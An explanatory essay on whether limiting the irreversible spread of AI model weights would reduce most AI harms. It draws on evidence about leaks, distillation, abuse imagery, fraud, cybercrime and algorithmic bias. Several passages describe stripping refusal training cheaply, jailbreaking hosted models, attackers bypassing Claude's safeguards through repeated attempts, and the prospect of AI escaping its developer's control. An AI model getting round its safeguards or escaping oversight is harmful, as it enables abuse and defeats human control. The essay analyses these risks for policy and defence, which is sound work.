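# Would stopping the irreversible spread of AI capabilities also reduce most other AI harms?

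## What is irreversible proliferation, and what is being claimed about it?

Irreversible proliferation is the spread of an AI capability to people or organisations from whom nobody can take it back. It can happen when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, when someone leaks or steals a model, or when a rival trains a new model to imitate an existing one. Since about 2023, researchers, companies and governments have proposed controls on spread, which are measures to prevent or delay it. They include better security for models, tests before release, licences for developers and limits on open publication. Many advocates of these controls want to prevent a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI. Some also hold that the controls would reduce most other AI harms. Whether they are right depends partly on what a model is and what copying it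 involves.

### Weights and who holds them

Training an AI model mainly produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights determine how the model behaves by setting how much each part of an input counts towards the output. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the output is good enough, and this is the expensive step. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, put the cost of training at tens of millions of dollars for the large models of the time, and the cost of modifying a finished model at a few hundred dollars. The weights are stored as a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model and change it.

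A hosted model stays on servers controlled by its developer or a company working with the developer. Users send it text and get text back, but they never hold the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", which Özcan and colleagues think overstates how open they are, since the developer usually keeps back the training data and often much of the code. The distinction between open-weight and open-source models is minor for questions about spread, because the weights are what a person needs to run the model or adapt it to a new purpose.

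A company can host a model for a year and then publish its weights, but once it has published them it cannot take them back. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the problem. That position runs somewhat against the interests of one of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models. A licence can forbid military or criminal use of downloaded weights, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that Meta's licence prohibited.

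### How capabilities spread

Open release is the simplest way for AI capabilities to spread irreversibly. The developer can later delete its download page, but by then other people have saved copies of the model offline and shared them, and nobody keeps a list of who has them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of a released model as spreading "internationally and irreversibly".

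The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a language model that Meta launched in February 2023. Meta let researchers apply for the weights, in effect a middle course between hosting and open release. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*. In March, a group at Stanford spent under $600 to make Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA (training it a little further) on text from an OpenAI model. The group took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for rebuilding it remained public. A leak is permanent for the same reason that a release is, but in a leak the developer never decided that the model was fit for the public. The French developer Mistral also reported a leak after someone anonymously posted a link to its weights on the forum 4chan, according to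 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a submission to a US government agency.

The main difference between a thief and a leaker is that a thief keeps quiet, so the victim may not know for weeks what was taken. Fireworks AI, an American start-up that stores models and data for its customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials. At first it reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October intruders got into its development machines through a breach at a cloud supplier. On 10 November the company confirmed that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, as 林 (2026) reported from Taiwan in *警惕AI資安風險*. Fireworks AI has since replaced credentials and isolated the affected systems, which prevents another theft by the same route but does not recover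 what was taken. Incomplete weights may well be useless by themselves, in which case this was a near miss.

Distillation needs no access to the original model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as training in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". The student's developer sends the hosted teacher an enormous number of questions, collects the answers and trains on them. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Z.AI, of doing this to variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk reported the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) across millions of interactions since late 2024. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, when Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)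 described the use of proxy accounts to evade detection. A host can close such accounts when it spots them, but it cannot remove what the student has already learnt, and the student's developer holds the new model's weights and may publish them.

A second developer might also build a comparable model independently. It is doubtful that this counts as proliferation, since nothing has left the first developer's hands and the definition the Centre for Future Generations uses covers only open access, leaks and theft. But the result for everyone else is much the same, and matching a given model takes less and less computation. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months on average, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. At the average rate, the same performance would take about 140 times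 less computation after five years, though Kembery warns that progress may hit a ceiling. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by only six months to a year. Because independent development involves no copy to recall or leak to plug, any control has to act on the chips or the training.

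### What a developer loses with the weights

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the host of a model can do after release: monitor use, limit how much each person uses the model, revoke an abuser's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue it. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses each of these powers over that copy. A company that both hosts and publishes a model can still police its own servers, but the people it catches there can switch to a downloaded copy.

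Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid that training in a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the published model is therefore weak evidence about altered copies, which nobody has to test before using. Flaws are also hard to fix. A company that hosts a model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it, and a fraudster has no reason to. The developer also has no record of use for investigators to examine, and anyone running the model locally can remove the marks that would identify its output as machine-made.

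In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable and Mythos, out of public access by applying export controls to them. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, objected to the secrecy of the process and its weak legal basis. The order could take effect because Anthropic still controlled the models' weights, whereas no such order could have withdrawn LLaMA once its weights had leaked.

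But hosting a model gives its owner only limited control over how people use it. Users can "jailbreak" hosted models by finding prompts that get around the safeguards, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that this may be easier to do than to prevent. Tse and colleagues add that hosts see little of what people do with the output. For example, a host may not be able to tell whether a request for a polite letter about an unpaid invoice comes from a clerk or a scammer.

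The loss of control over a published model is also incomplete. Running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from frontier models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Researchers have also worked on models that run only on particular chips, and on models that resist retraining for specified tasks. In 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judged that without such methods there was likely no way to regain control over weights already in wide circulation. "Irreversible" therefore seems to describe the copying accurately, but it describes the harm less well, because the harm also depends on who can use the copy and what defences they meet.

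### The licensing proposals of 2023

The LLaMA leak happened around the same time as the first serious proposals to license AI in the United States. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, witnesses advocated licensing and transparency requirements, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023). In July, Bloomberg Law's *Internal Policy Memo Shows How OpenAI Is Willing to Be Regulated* (2023) reported that OpenAI supported government licences for anyone who wanted to develop advanced AI systems.

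In the fullest version of the idea, described in the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the government would track and license the hardware for advanced AI, track and license the creation of models, and license their dissemination. In an example from Lawfare, OpenAI applies for one licence to train a model in an approved Microsoft data centre and another to offer it to customers. Licensing only dissemination would leave a gap, because a thief could steal a model from a poorly secured data centre before anyone applied to release it. Hardware was a convenient place to start. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, pointed out in GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023) that few organisations can afford thousands of advanced chips, so a regulator could track large concentrations of them. He thought oversight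 of hardware, training and deployment could "substantially" reduce the risk from malevolent bots.

Matheny's colleague Jeff Alstott gave the Senate a more detailed account that September in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He testified that once a developer publishes an entire model, "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped", and that national security would require oversight of hardware, training and release. He wanted owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips to report them to the government. Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times the largest training run at the time, would be subject to security rules. Independent assessors would examine the most advanced projects before, during and after training, and could hold back a model that was not safe enough.

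The dangers Alstott names in his testimony are biological, cyber and nuclear weapons, progressively more general AI, and threats nobody has yet conceived. Two of his six recommendations concern companies that synthesise genetic material rather than AI models. He argues that oversight is necessary for national security. He nowhere suggests that his measures would deal with most of the harm AI does, which would be a much stronger claim.

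No comprehensive licensing statute followed. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed mandatory licensing of new models, and the export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days later. The Center for American Progress calls the outcome a de facto licensing regime.

### Which harms, and compared with what

Whether a measure would reduce "most AI harms" depends on which harms are counted. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, from fraud to weapons. Ordinary-use harm comes from AI that someone uses as its owner intended, such as a hiring tool that marks down applicants from one group. The employer who runs the biased tool is a legitimate customer, so a host watching for abuse would not notice a problem. The spread of AI can also contribute to ordinary-use harm. Tse and colleagues observe that when many products rest on a few open models, a bias in one of those models passes into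 all the products built on it, and its developer cannot impose a correction. A hosted model can have the same bias, and it will do the same damage until somebody fixes it.

Harms also differ in size. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse. Existential risk is its extreme form, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alstott's lone attacker who starts a pandemic and kills millions would cause a catastrophe but most likely not extinction. The difference matters for controls on spread because that attacker needs access to a model, whereas an AI system might escape human control from its own developer's servers. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects open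 release to make it worse with future systems, since careless holders of the weights would be less likely to take the precautions those systems need. The first position is about present evidence and the second is about models that do not yet exist, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Then there is the question of the baseline. The total risk of a model is all the harm that might come of its use. The marginal risk of releasing it is what the release adds:

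marginal risk = chance of harm with the release − chance of harm without it

A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to a world that already contains textbooks, search engines and other people's models. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical know-how in biological work. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models on this test came within five points of the estimated level of human experts. That result is alarming if judged by total risk, but the release added little on this test because open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI already performed comparably. Small marginal risks can still add up. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises the chance of some disaster by one percentage point over the model before, each can truthfully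 report a small marginal risk, even though the chance ends up ten points higher.

### Three claims

People who think that stopping irreversible spread would also deal with most other AI harms usually hold two further opinions, and it helps to name each.

- Coverage: controls on spread would also reduce most other AI harms.
- Priority: catastrophic risk is the right main reason for those controls.
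- Convergence: people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction should back the same policies.

No single canonical text states all three claims, and none of them follows from the others. Suppose that most everyday harm is fraud and fake sexual images that people make with downloaded models, and that the only real danger of catastrophe comes from systems that a developer trains and never releases. Coverage would then be true, but priority would be false because controls on spread would not reduce the danger of catastrophe. Convergence would also be false, because people worried about everyday harm should want controls on spread, while people worried about catastrophe should want limits on training.

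Suppose that a published model could help a small group cause a pandemic, but that most other harm comes from hiring, lending and welfare systems that work as their owners intend. The priority claim would then be true, but the coverage claim would be false because controls on spread would not reduce most of that other harm. A campaigner against discrimination would have more useful policies to ask for, and might oppose the controls to keep open models available for outside audit.

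Convergence can also hold on its own. If the worst dangers of both kinds come from hosted models that companies rush to release, both groups have reason to back independent testing and legal liability, but controls on spread do little for either.

Authors tend to hold only some of these claims. Alstott's testimony comes close to priority. So does the submission from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but it doesn't assert coverage. The institute grants that AI poses many other important risks and sets them aside as outside its expertise. Kolt (2024) comes nearer to convergence, arguing that policymakers are responsible both for fairness, privacy and accountability and for broader, longer-term risks, but two quite separate policies could meet that responsibility. Matheny's "substantially" is the closest of the 2023 statements to coverage, but he was speaking of malevolent bots, and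 so mainly of misuse. *AI Regulation*, an essay on four leading kinds of proposal in the United States, including licensing, finds that such proposals tend to be a poor match for the harm they target. This is a general reason for caution about coverage. If a law can be a poor match even for the harm it targets, the claim that it also reduces other harms needs evidence in each case.

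## How much everyday misuse would controls on spread prevent?

The coverage claim is most likely to hold for misuse, because a scammer or an abuser must get a tool before doing harm with it, and controls on spread would keep some tools out of reach. How much misuse the controls would prevent depends on which tools offenders use now and what they would do without those tools.

### From a published model to a victim

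Harm from open weights begins when a developer publishes a model. Someone then alters the model to stop it refusing harmful requests and shares the altered version. Other people download it and run it on their own machines, where each use costs very little and nobody monitors it. What they make reaches a victim by ordinary means, such as a phone call, an email or a school group chat.

There is good evidence for the early links. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer can publish filters alongside a model but cannot make anyone use them. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk to other safety researchers, Casper said there were about 7,000 openly shared models that people had deliberately stripped of safeguards. That count is a poor guide to the number of victims, though, because many people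 want an unfiltered model for fiction, research or curiosity.

Controls on spread would cut the chain at its first link. What they achieve can be written as a product:

misuse prevented = cases of misuse × share that used open-weight tools × share of those in which the offender would have found no substitute

If 600 of 1,000 cases involved open-weight tools, and a quarter of those 600 offenders would have given up without them, the controls would prevent 150 cases. Controls that start now cannot remove the models that developers have already published, and offenders could use those instead of new ones. Such controls would therefore prevent only the harm that newer models make possible or easier.

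Hardly anyone has measured the share of everyday misuse that involves open-weight tools, though it is measurable in principle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses fraud, influence campaigns and cyberattacks at length without dividing the cases by type of model. One reason for the gap is that misuse of hosted models is easier to see. A company that hosts a model can see its own users, and several companies publish accounts of the abusers they catch, but nobody can do this for a model running on a stranger's computer. Documented cases therefore probably overstate the role of hosted models in fraud, hacking and propaganda, by an unknown amount. For sexual images, they may instead overstate the role of open-weight models, because much of the evidence comes from forums whose members have strong reasons to work offline.

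### Sexual images of children and adults

The best evidence on tools comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 that showed realistic abuse. IWF analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw that year.

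Several counts show how fast the problem is growing. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of IWF reports that contained AI-generated imagery, and IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives the number of videos. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) has more recent figures for images. The last row of the table, from CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, covers children who told a British helpline that someone had faked a sexual image of them. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

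| Count | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery (The Independent) | 193 | 491 | – |
| AI-generated abuse videos (IWF) | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| AI-generated abuse images (Pandey) | – | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Children's reports of suspected fakes (CADE) | – | 397 | 420 |

IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* states that analysts confirmed abuse imagery of all kinds in 312,030 reports in 2025. The 491 reports with AI imagery are about 0.16% of that total. The true share is probably higher, because analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or embedded data indicates it, and the best fakes now pass for photographs.

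Open-weight models very likely account for most of this material among committed offenders, though nobody has published a figure. IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for these offenders and gives convincing reasons. The models run offline, accept any request and have no moderator. On a single forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 small add-on models for image generators, some of which reproduced the likeness of identified abuse victims or child actors. Members of such forums warn one another against cloud services, where the company might trace them, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use them. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for synthetic abuse imagery, citing IWF's earlier work and 2025 research by Hawkins and colleagues.

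The rise in videos from 13 to 3,443 is the closest thing to a test of what a new release adds. IWF notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in the same year. If that explains most of the rise, new releases matter a lot even though older models stay in circulation, because the older models could not make convincing video. But IWF also warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so a single year's rise cannot separate the effect of new models from the effect of possible changes in searching and reporting.

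Even so, most of the licensing proposals of 2023 would have done little about image generators. Alstott's proposed security rules, for example, covered only training runs larger than any at the time, so they applied to no existing image generator. Offenders can adapt these models on an ordinary home computer. A regime meant to prevent pandemics and loss of control would have to cover far smaller models to affect the kind of misuse that depends most clearly on open weights.

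For sexual images of adults, there is more evidence about the victims than about the tools used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Many such images come from "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions a study in which 19 of 20 popular apps specialised in undressing women.

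Nudify apps are hard to classify as misuse of either open or hosted models. Someone who uploads a classmate's photograph never handles any weights, and so looks like the user of a hosted model. But the app's operator needs a model that will undress people on request, and a modified open-weight model is the obvious candidate. If most operators use such models, controls on release could have prevented much of this abuse, at least before suitable models were public. Now that they are public, it is easier to act against the operators, who have to advertise, take payment and keep their apps online. In December 2025 the British government committed to banning the supply of such tools.

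The offenders in these cases are often children themselves. In 2024, fake sexual images spread through more than 200 South Korean schools, universities and military units, and over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers, according to IWF. It seems unlikely that many of them had installed and adapted a model on their own, so they probably relied on tools that other people had made easy to use.

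### Fraud and impersonation

No dataset in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the share of AI-assisted frauds that used open-weight tools. The report describes executives who authorised transfers of millions after dealing with a faked colleague, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a relative. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database in which incidents involving AI-generated content have risen steeply since 2021. But the database collects reported incidents, and fraud victims are often too embarrassed to report them.

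A fraudster usually needs only a convincing message, and hosted models routinely write them. The report reproduces an email that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a hosted model, wrote in a phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues (2024). Using a profile of the target that AI had also compiled, the model wrote a courteous invitation to join a research project, with a link to further details. As with the letter about an unpaid invoice, a host could hardly tell this email from a genuine one.

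Fraudsters also don't need the newest model. In one experiment, people who chatted by text for five minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, judged it to be human 77% of the time. Models that write at least as well have very likely been free to download for some time, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. The share of offenders with no substitute is therefore probably close to zero for written fraud.

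Voice cloning could be a partial exception. Listeners in one study mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. A company that hosts a cloning service can demand proof that a customer owns the voice, and it could also keep records that would help the police catch fraudsters it failed to stop. The benefit depends on hosts keeping records, police asking for them, and fraudsters being unable to use the cloning models already in circulation.

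### Cybercrime

Most of the detailed evidence on AI in hacking comes from the companies whose models the hackers used. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had run a cyber-espionage campaign using Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the attackers automated 80–90% of the effort involved in an intrusion and stepped in only at critical decision points. That figure doesn't measure how many targets the attackers broke into or how much AI added to the damage.

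Several other developers have reported that groups linked to governments use their models to study known software flaws and write code. Criminals also buy ready-made AI tools on underground markets, and Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models retrained specifically for malicious tasks. Both routes are used, but there is no count of how much misuse takes each. It is also unclear how much AI of any kind has added to the harm. The report judged that AI made a limited contribution, probably secondary to other causes, to the rise in data and password theft between 2024 and 2025. It expressed much higher confidence that AI had contributed to the rise in phishing, which even the least capable open model can help with.

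Controls on spread could preserve a company's ability to cut off attackers who use its AI models. For example, one experimental kind of malware contacts an AI service after infecting a machine and requests new code that will evade antivirus software. The company that runs the service can disable the malware by suspending the attacker's account, but this wouldn't work if the malware carried its own model. At the start of 2026, models that could write such code were too large to carry. That obstacle will shrink as small models improve, and a capable small model with open weights would be more useful to these attackers than a far stronger one on a company's server.

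Some developers now also restrict their most sensitive cyber products to vetted organisations. This helps only while the weights stay private and no comparable model is public. In cybercrime, then, the best argument for controls on spread is based on what attackers may do with the next models. The argument from recorded incidents is weaker, because the most sophisticated campaign on record needed a very capable model but not an open one.

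### Influence campaigns

Covert political campaigns have readily adopted AI. Most documented examples again come from hosts, which have found accounts using their models to write material for fake personas. The hosts investigated how far this material spread and found little sign that people shared it widely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also states that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. On that figure, no control on AI could have reduced flagged content by more than about 1%. Controls on spread would have achieved that much only if all the AI-generated content came from open-weight models and its makers would have produced nothing without them. The true proportion may be higher, because AI text is hard to recognise, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

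Experiments on persuasion suggest why the effect is small. In a study with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda shifted agreement by 21.2 percentage points, while real covert propaganda by human writers shifted it by 23. Propagandists without AI already have writers who are about as good. Getting people to see and believe a message amid everything else they read is harder, and according to the report, distribution often costs more than writing.

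Stronger models persuade somewhat better. One estimate is that each tenfold increase in training computation adds about 1.8 percentage points to how far a model shifts people's opinions. By that estimate, withholding a model trained with 100 times the computation of public models would deny a propagandist about 3.6 points. That figure is for laboratory conditions, where participants have agreed to read or talk. The difference would matter if AI systems came to hold long personal conversations with millions of voters, but it has little bearing on the fake accounts that companies have caught so far.

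### When the host is the source of the harm

The clearest case of mass misuse without open weights is the sexualised images that people made around January 2026 with Grok, xAI's hosted model. IWF cites a Guardian report on a study that found Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 270,000 a day. That figure is not comparable with IWF's 8,029, because it counts sexualised images of every sort, while IWF's figure covers only items that trained analysts had examined and judged to show realistic child sexual abuse.

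IWF itself has much less evidence about Grok. In January its analysts saw an offender post 16 images that he claimed to have made with the Grok Imagine tool. Three met the legal threshold for child abuse imagery, in the least severe category, and analysts considered eight of the others exploitative. IWF could not verify which tool he had used. Other members of such forums were mostly unwilling to use Grok because they feared arrest.

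These findings suggest that committed offenders put up with the trouble of installing an open model in return for anonymity, while a far larger number of people will make a degrading picture of someone if a popular service lets them do so in a few seconds. IWF remarks that Grok was easier to use than many open models. Controls on spread would have prevented none of the Grok images. The company could have blocked such requests from the start but lacked a sufficient reason to do so. Legal liability or testing by outsiders could provide one. The British government has moved to let bodies such as IWF test models for their capacity to produce abuse imagery, a measure that could apply whether a developer plans to host a model or publish it.

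The Claude campaign went differently, since Anthropic did have safeguards against hacking and the attackers got past them, as attackers often do. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) published the same month, sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts can bypass a model's safeguards about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7%, so the attackers' success depends mostly on repeated attempts. A host can notice an account that keeps making forbidden requests and close it after the third or fourth, but somebody with a downloaded copy can keep trying indefinitely.

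Hosting also allowed Anthropic to find out what had happened and publish it. If the attackers had run the same operation on a downloaded model, the victims might have known that someone had broken in, but there would probably have been no record of how much of the work the AI had done. So some misuse that moves from open models to hosted ones will continue, and some will end when the host catches the user. The product calculated earlier omits this second effect, so it slightly understates what controls on spread can do. The size of the effect depends on how well hosts monitor their users, which varies a good deal between Anthropic and Grok as it was in January 2026.

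The two cases have little else in common. The spies wanted a model good enough to carry out most of an intrusion, while the people using Grok wanted a convenient picture editor, and many of them could have used older technology. Fraud and propaganda are closer to the Grok case. Limits on publishing advanced models would not stop offenders who can do the same harm with a less advanced model or a closed one.

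Hosted and open models can also contribute to the same crime. IWF's analysts found offenders asking mainstream chatbots for technical help with running open image generators, while hiding their purpose. The open models produced the images, but the offenders might have failed without help from the hosted ones.

### What safeguards inside open weights can do

Controls on spread can still allow a developer to publish models, and the developer can try to publish one that never had the dangerous ability. The most promising method is to filter out the training data from which the model would learn it. Casper and colleagues explain that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, and that removing knowledge afterwards is difficult. An abuser has much less to recover if the model never learned the material.

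In the leading demonstration, which Casper described in his talk, researchers left a large amount of text relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model resisted retraining for harm about ten times better than models with earlier protections, which developers had added at the end of training. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training. It also removed many harmless documents, which could make a model worse at legitimate biology.

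Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but does much less against simple tendencies, such as abusive language, or against narrow topics. Results also depend on how the filtering is done, since Wallace and colleagues (2025) found that one version had no useful effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

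The uneven results of filtering count against the claim that stopping irreversible spread would also reduce most other AI harms. Filtering has worked best against biological weapons, which are a catastrophic risk. It helps least against fraud and propaganda, which rely on a general ability to write clearly and sound friendly. No developer could remove that ability and still have a useful product. Publishing only well-filtered models might therefore reduce the risk of a disaster considerably while leaving most everyday deception unchanged.

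Sexual imagery is the one everyday misuse for which filtering training data looks well suited. An image generator can produce abuse imagery by combining things it has learned separately, such as what children look like and what sexual activity looks like. If the training data contain no sexual material, the model doesn't learn the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this kind of filtering as an increasingly effective barrier to fake intimate images. Offenders can still get around it, because they collect and trade material for teaching models what the developer left out, but this takes extra work that an app operator or a teenager may not bother to do.

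In a second method, tamper resistance, developers try to train a model so that later retraining cannot easily restore a dangerous ability. According to Casper, the best techniques so far withstand a few dozen rounds of hostile adjustment, or a couple of hundred at most, which a patient attacker could exceed. He and his colleagues expect enough effort to defeat any such protection, and think the realistic aim is to make that effort burdensome. OpenAI had a somewhat better result with gpt-oss. Before release, it retrained the model for harm and reported that the altered versions still fell short of the level it classes as high capability. That test concerned severe dangers, however, and a model well below that level can still write convincing phishing emails.

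Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can also refuse to carry versions modified for abuse. This makes those versions harder for casual users to get, but it does not stop people who already know where to find a copy. It would not have affected the 202 add-on models that IWF found in December 2025, because offenders were sharing them on their own forum.

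## Which harms would remain, and are they the larger part?

Ordinary-use harm comes from legitimate users, such as employers and tax offices. If controls on spread worked perfectly, so that nobody could copy a capable model beyond its developer's control, some of these harms would shrink and others would continue unchanged. The effect would depend on whether a harm came from the data, a design choice, an institution's decision to buy the tool, or what its staff did with the results.

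### Health care: a score that predicted the wrong thing

Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose which patients with complicated illnesses get extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the extra care and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

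At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients, with about 26% more chronic illnesses around the automatic cut-off. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, without using race, and its makers treated those costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, about $1,800 a year less in this hospital's records, partly because Black patients find it harder to get care. Someone who had gone without treatment therefore got a low score, which reduced their chance of getting treatment.

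The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

The harm came from the spending records and from the choice of what to predict. The manufacturer sold the software as a proprietary product and the hospital used it for its stated purpose, so the harm did not require a leaked copy. In effect, the software was already under the kind of control that limits on spread are meant to achieve. The researchers could find the fault only because they had both the scores and the patients' medical records, which few outsiders ever get.

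### Welfare: the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. The model's indicators included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff who received a high-scoring file did not learn why it had scored high, so they had little chance of noticing when nationality was the reason.

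Most of the damage came afterwards. The authority read the law as all or nothing. If a parent had failed to supply a document or pay a small contribution, it could demand back a whole year's benefit, and debts sometimes reached tens of thousands of euros. It also refused ordinary payment plans to parents it judged grossly negligent, often on weak grounds. This affected tens of thousands of families. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, "Unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

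Without the model, officials would still have checked some families and ruined them over small mistakes, though they might have chosen those families in a less skewed way. Officials used the model to choose whom to suspect, but the penalties came from the law and the people who applied it. A rule against copying models would not have applied, because the authority ran the model itself, on its own claimants. The model was also far smaller than the systems that the 2023 licensing proposals were meant to cover.

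### Hiring: Mobley v. Workday

In 2023 Derek Mobley, an American job-seeker, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he claims the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. The case is unusual because he sued the vendor rather than the employers who turned him down. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) presents it as a test of whether companies that sell AI hiring tools can be held responsible for discrimination. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that Workday would have to answer claims that its software had unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies.

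No court has yet decided whether Workday's hiring software discriminates. The current dispute is over who may sue together. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a collective action for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. The plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the two filings. The judge will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

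The plaintiffs challenge three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third points recruiters to past applicants. Workday replies that two different companies built these features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them.

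The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not, and Workday argues that applicants report the same outcomes from both, rejection or silence. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most applications for most jobs end that way. A biased tool could lower one group's chances from, say, 4% to 2%, and nearly everyone would still report the same outcome. Detecting the bias would require comparing success rates between groups at both kinds of employer. Workday says the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not contain it. The public record therefore doesn't yet settle whether the features did any harm.

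The outcome of the lawsuit hardly matters for controls on spread, because on either side's account nobody copied a model beyond its developer's control. If the plaintiffs are right, the harm came from a vendor's design or the data behind it, and reached applicants through employers who had paid for the service. If Workday is right, any discrimination came from the employers' own recruiters.

### Credit and facial recognition

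Lending resembles the hospital case. A lender's scoring model is trained on the repayment records of past borrowers, which don't include people the lender turned down. If the lender used to refuse reliable applicants from one district, it cannot discover the mistake from this data, and the new model may lead it to keep refusing their neighbours. Lawful inputs such as a postcode can also stand in for race. The lender or a credit bureau already keeps the model secret from applicants and competitors, and has good commercial reasons to continue, so even perfect controls on copying would not change any of this.

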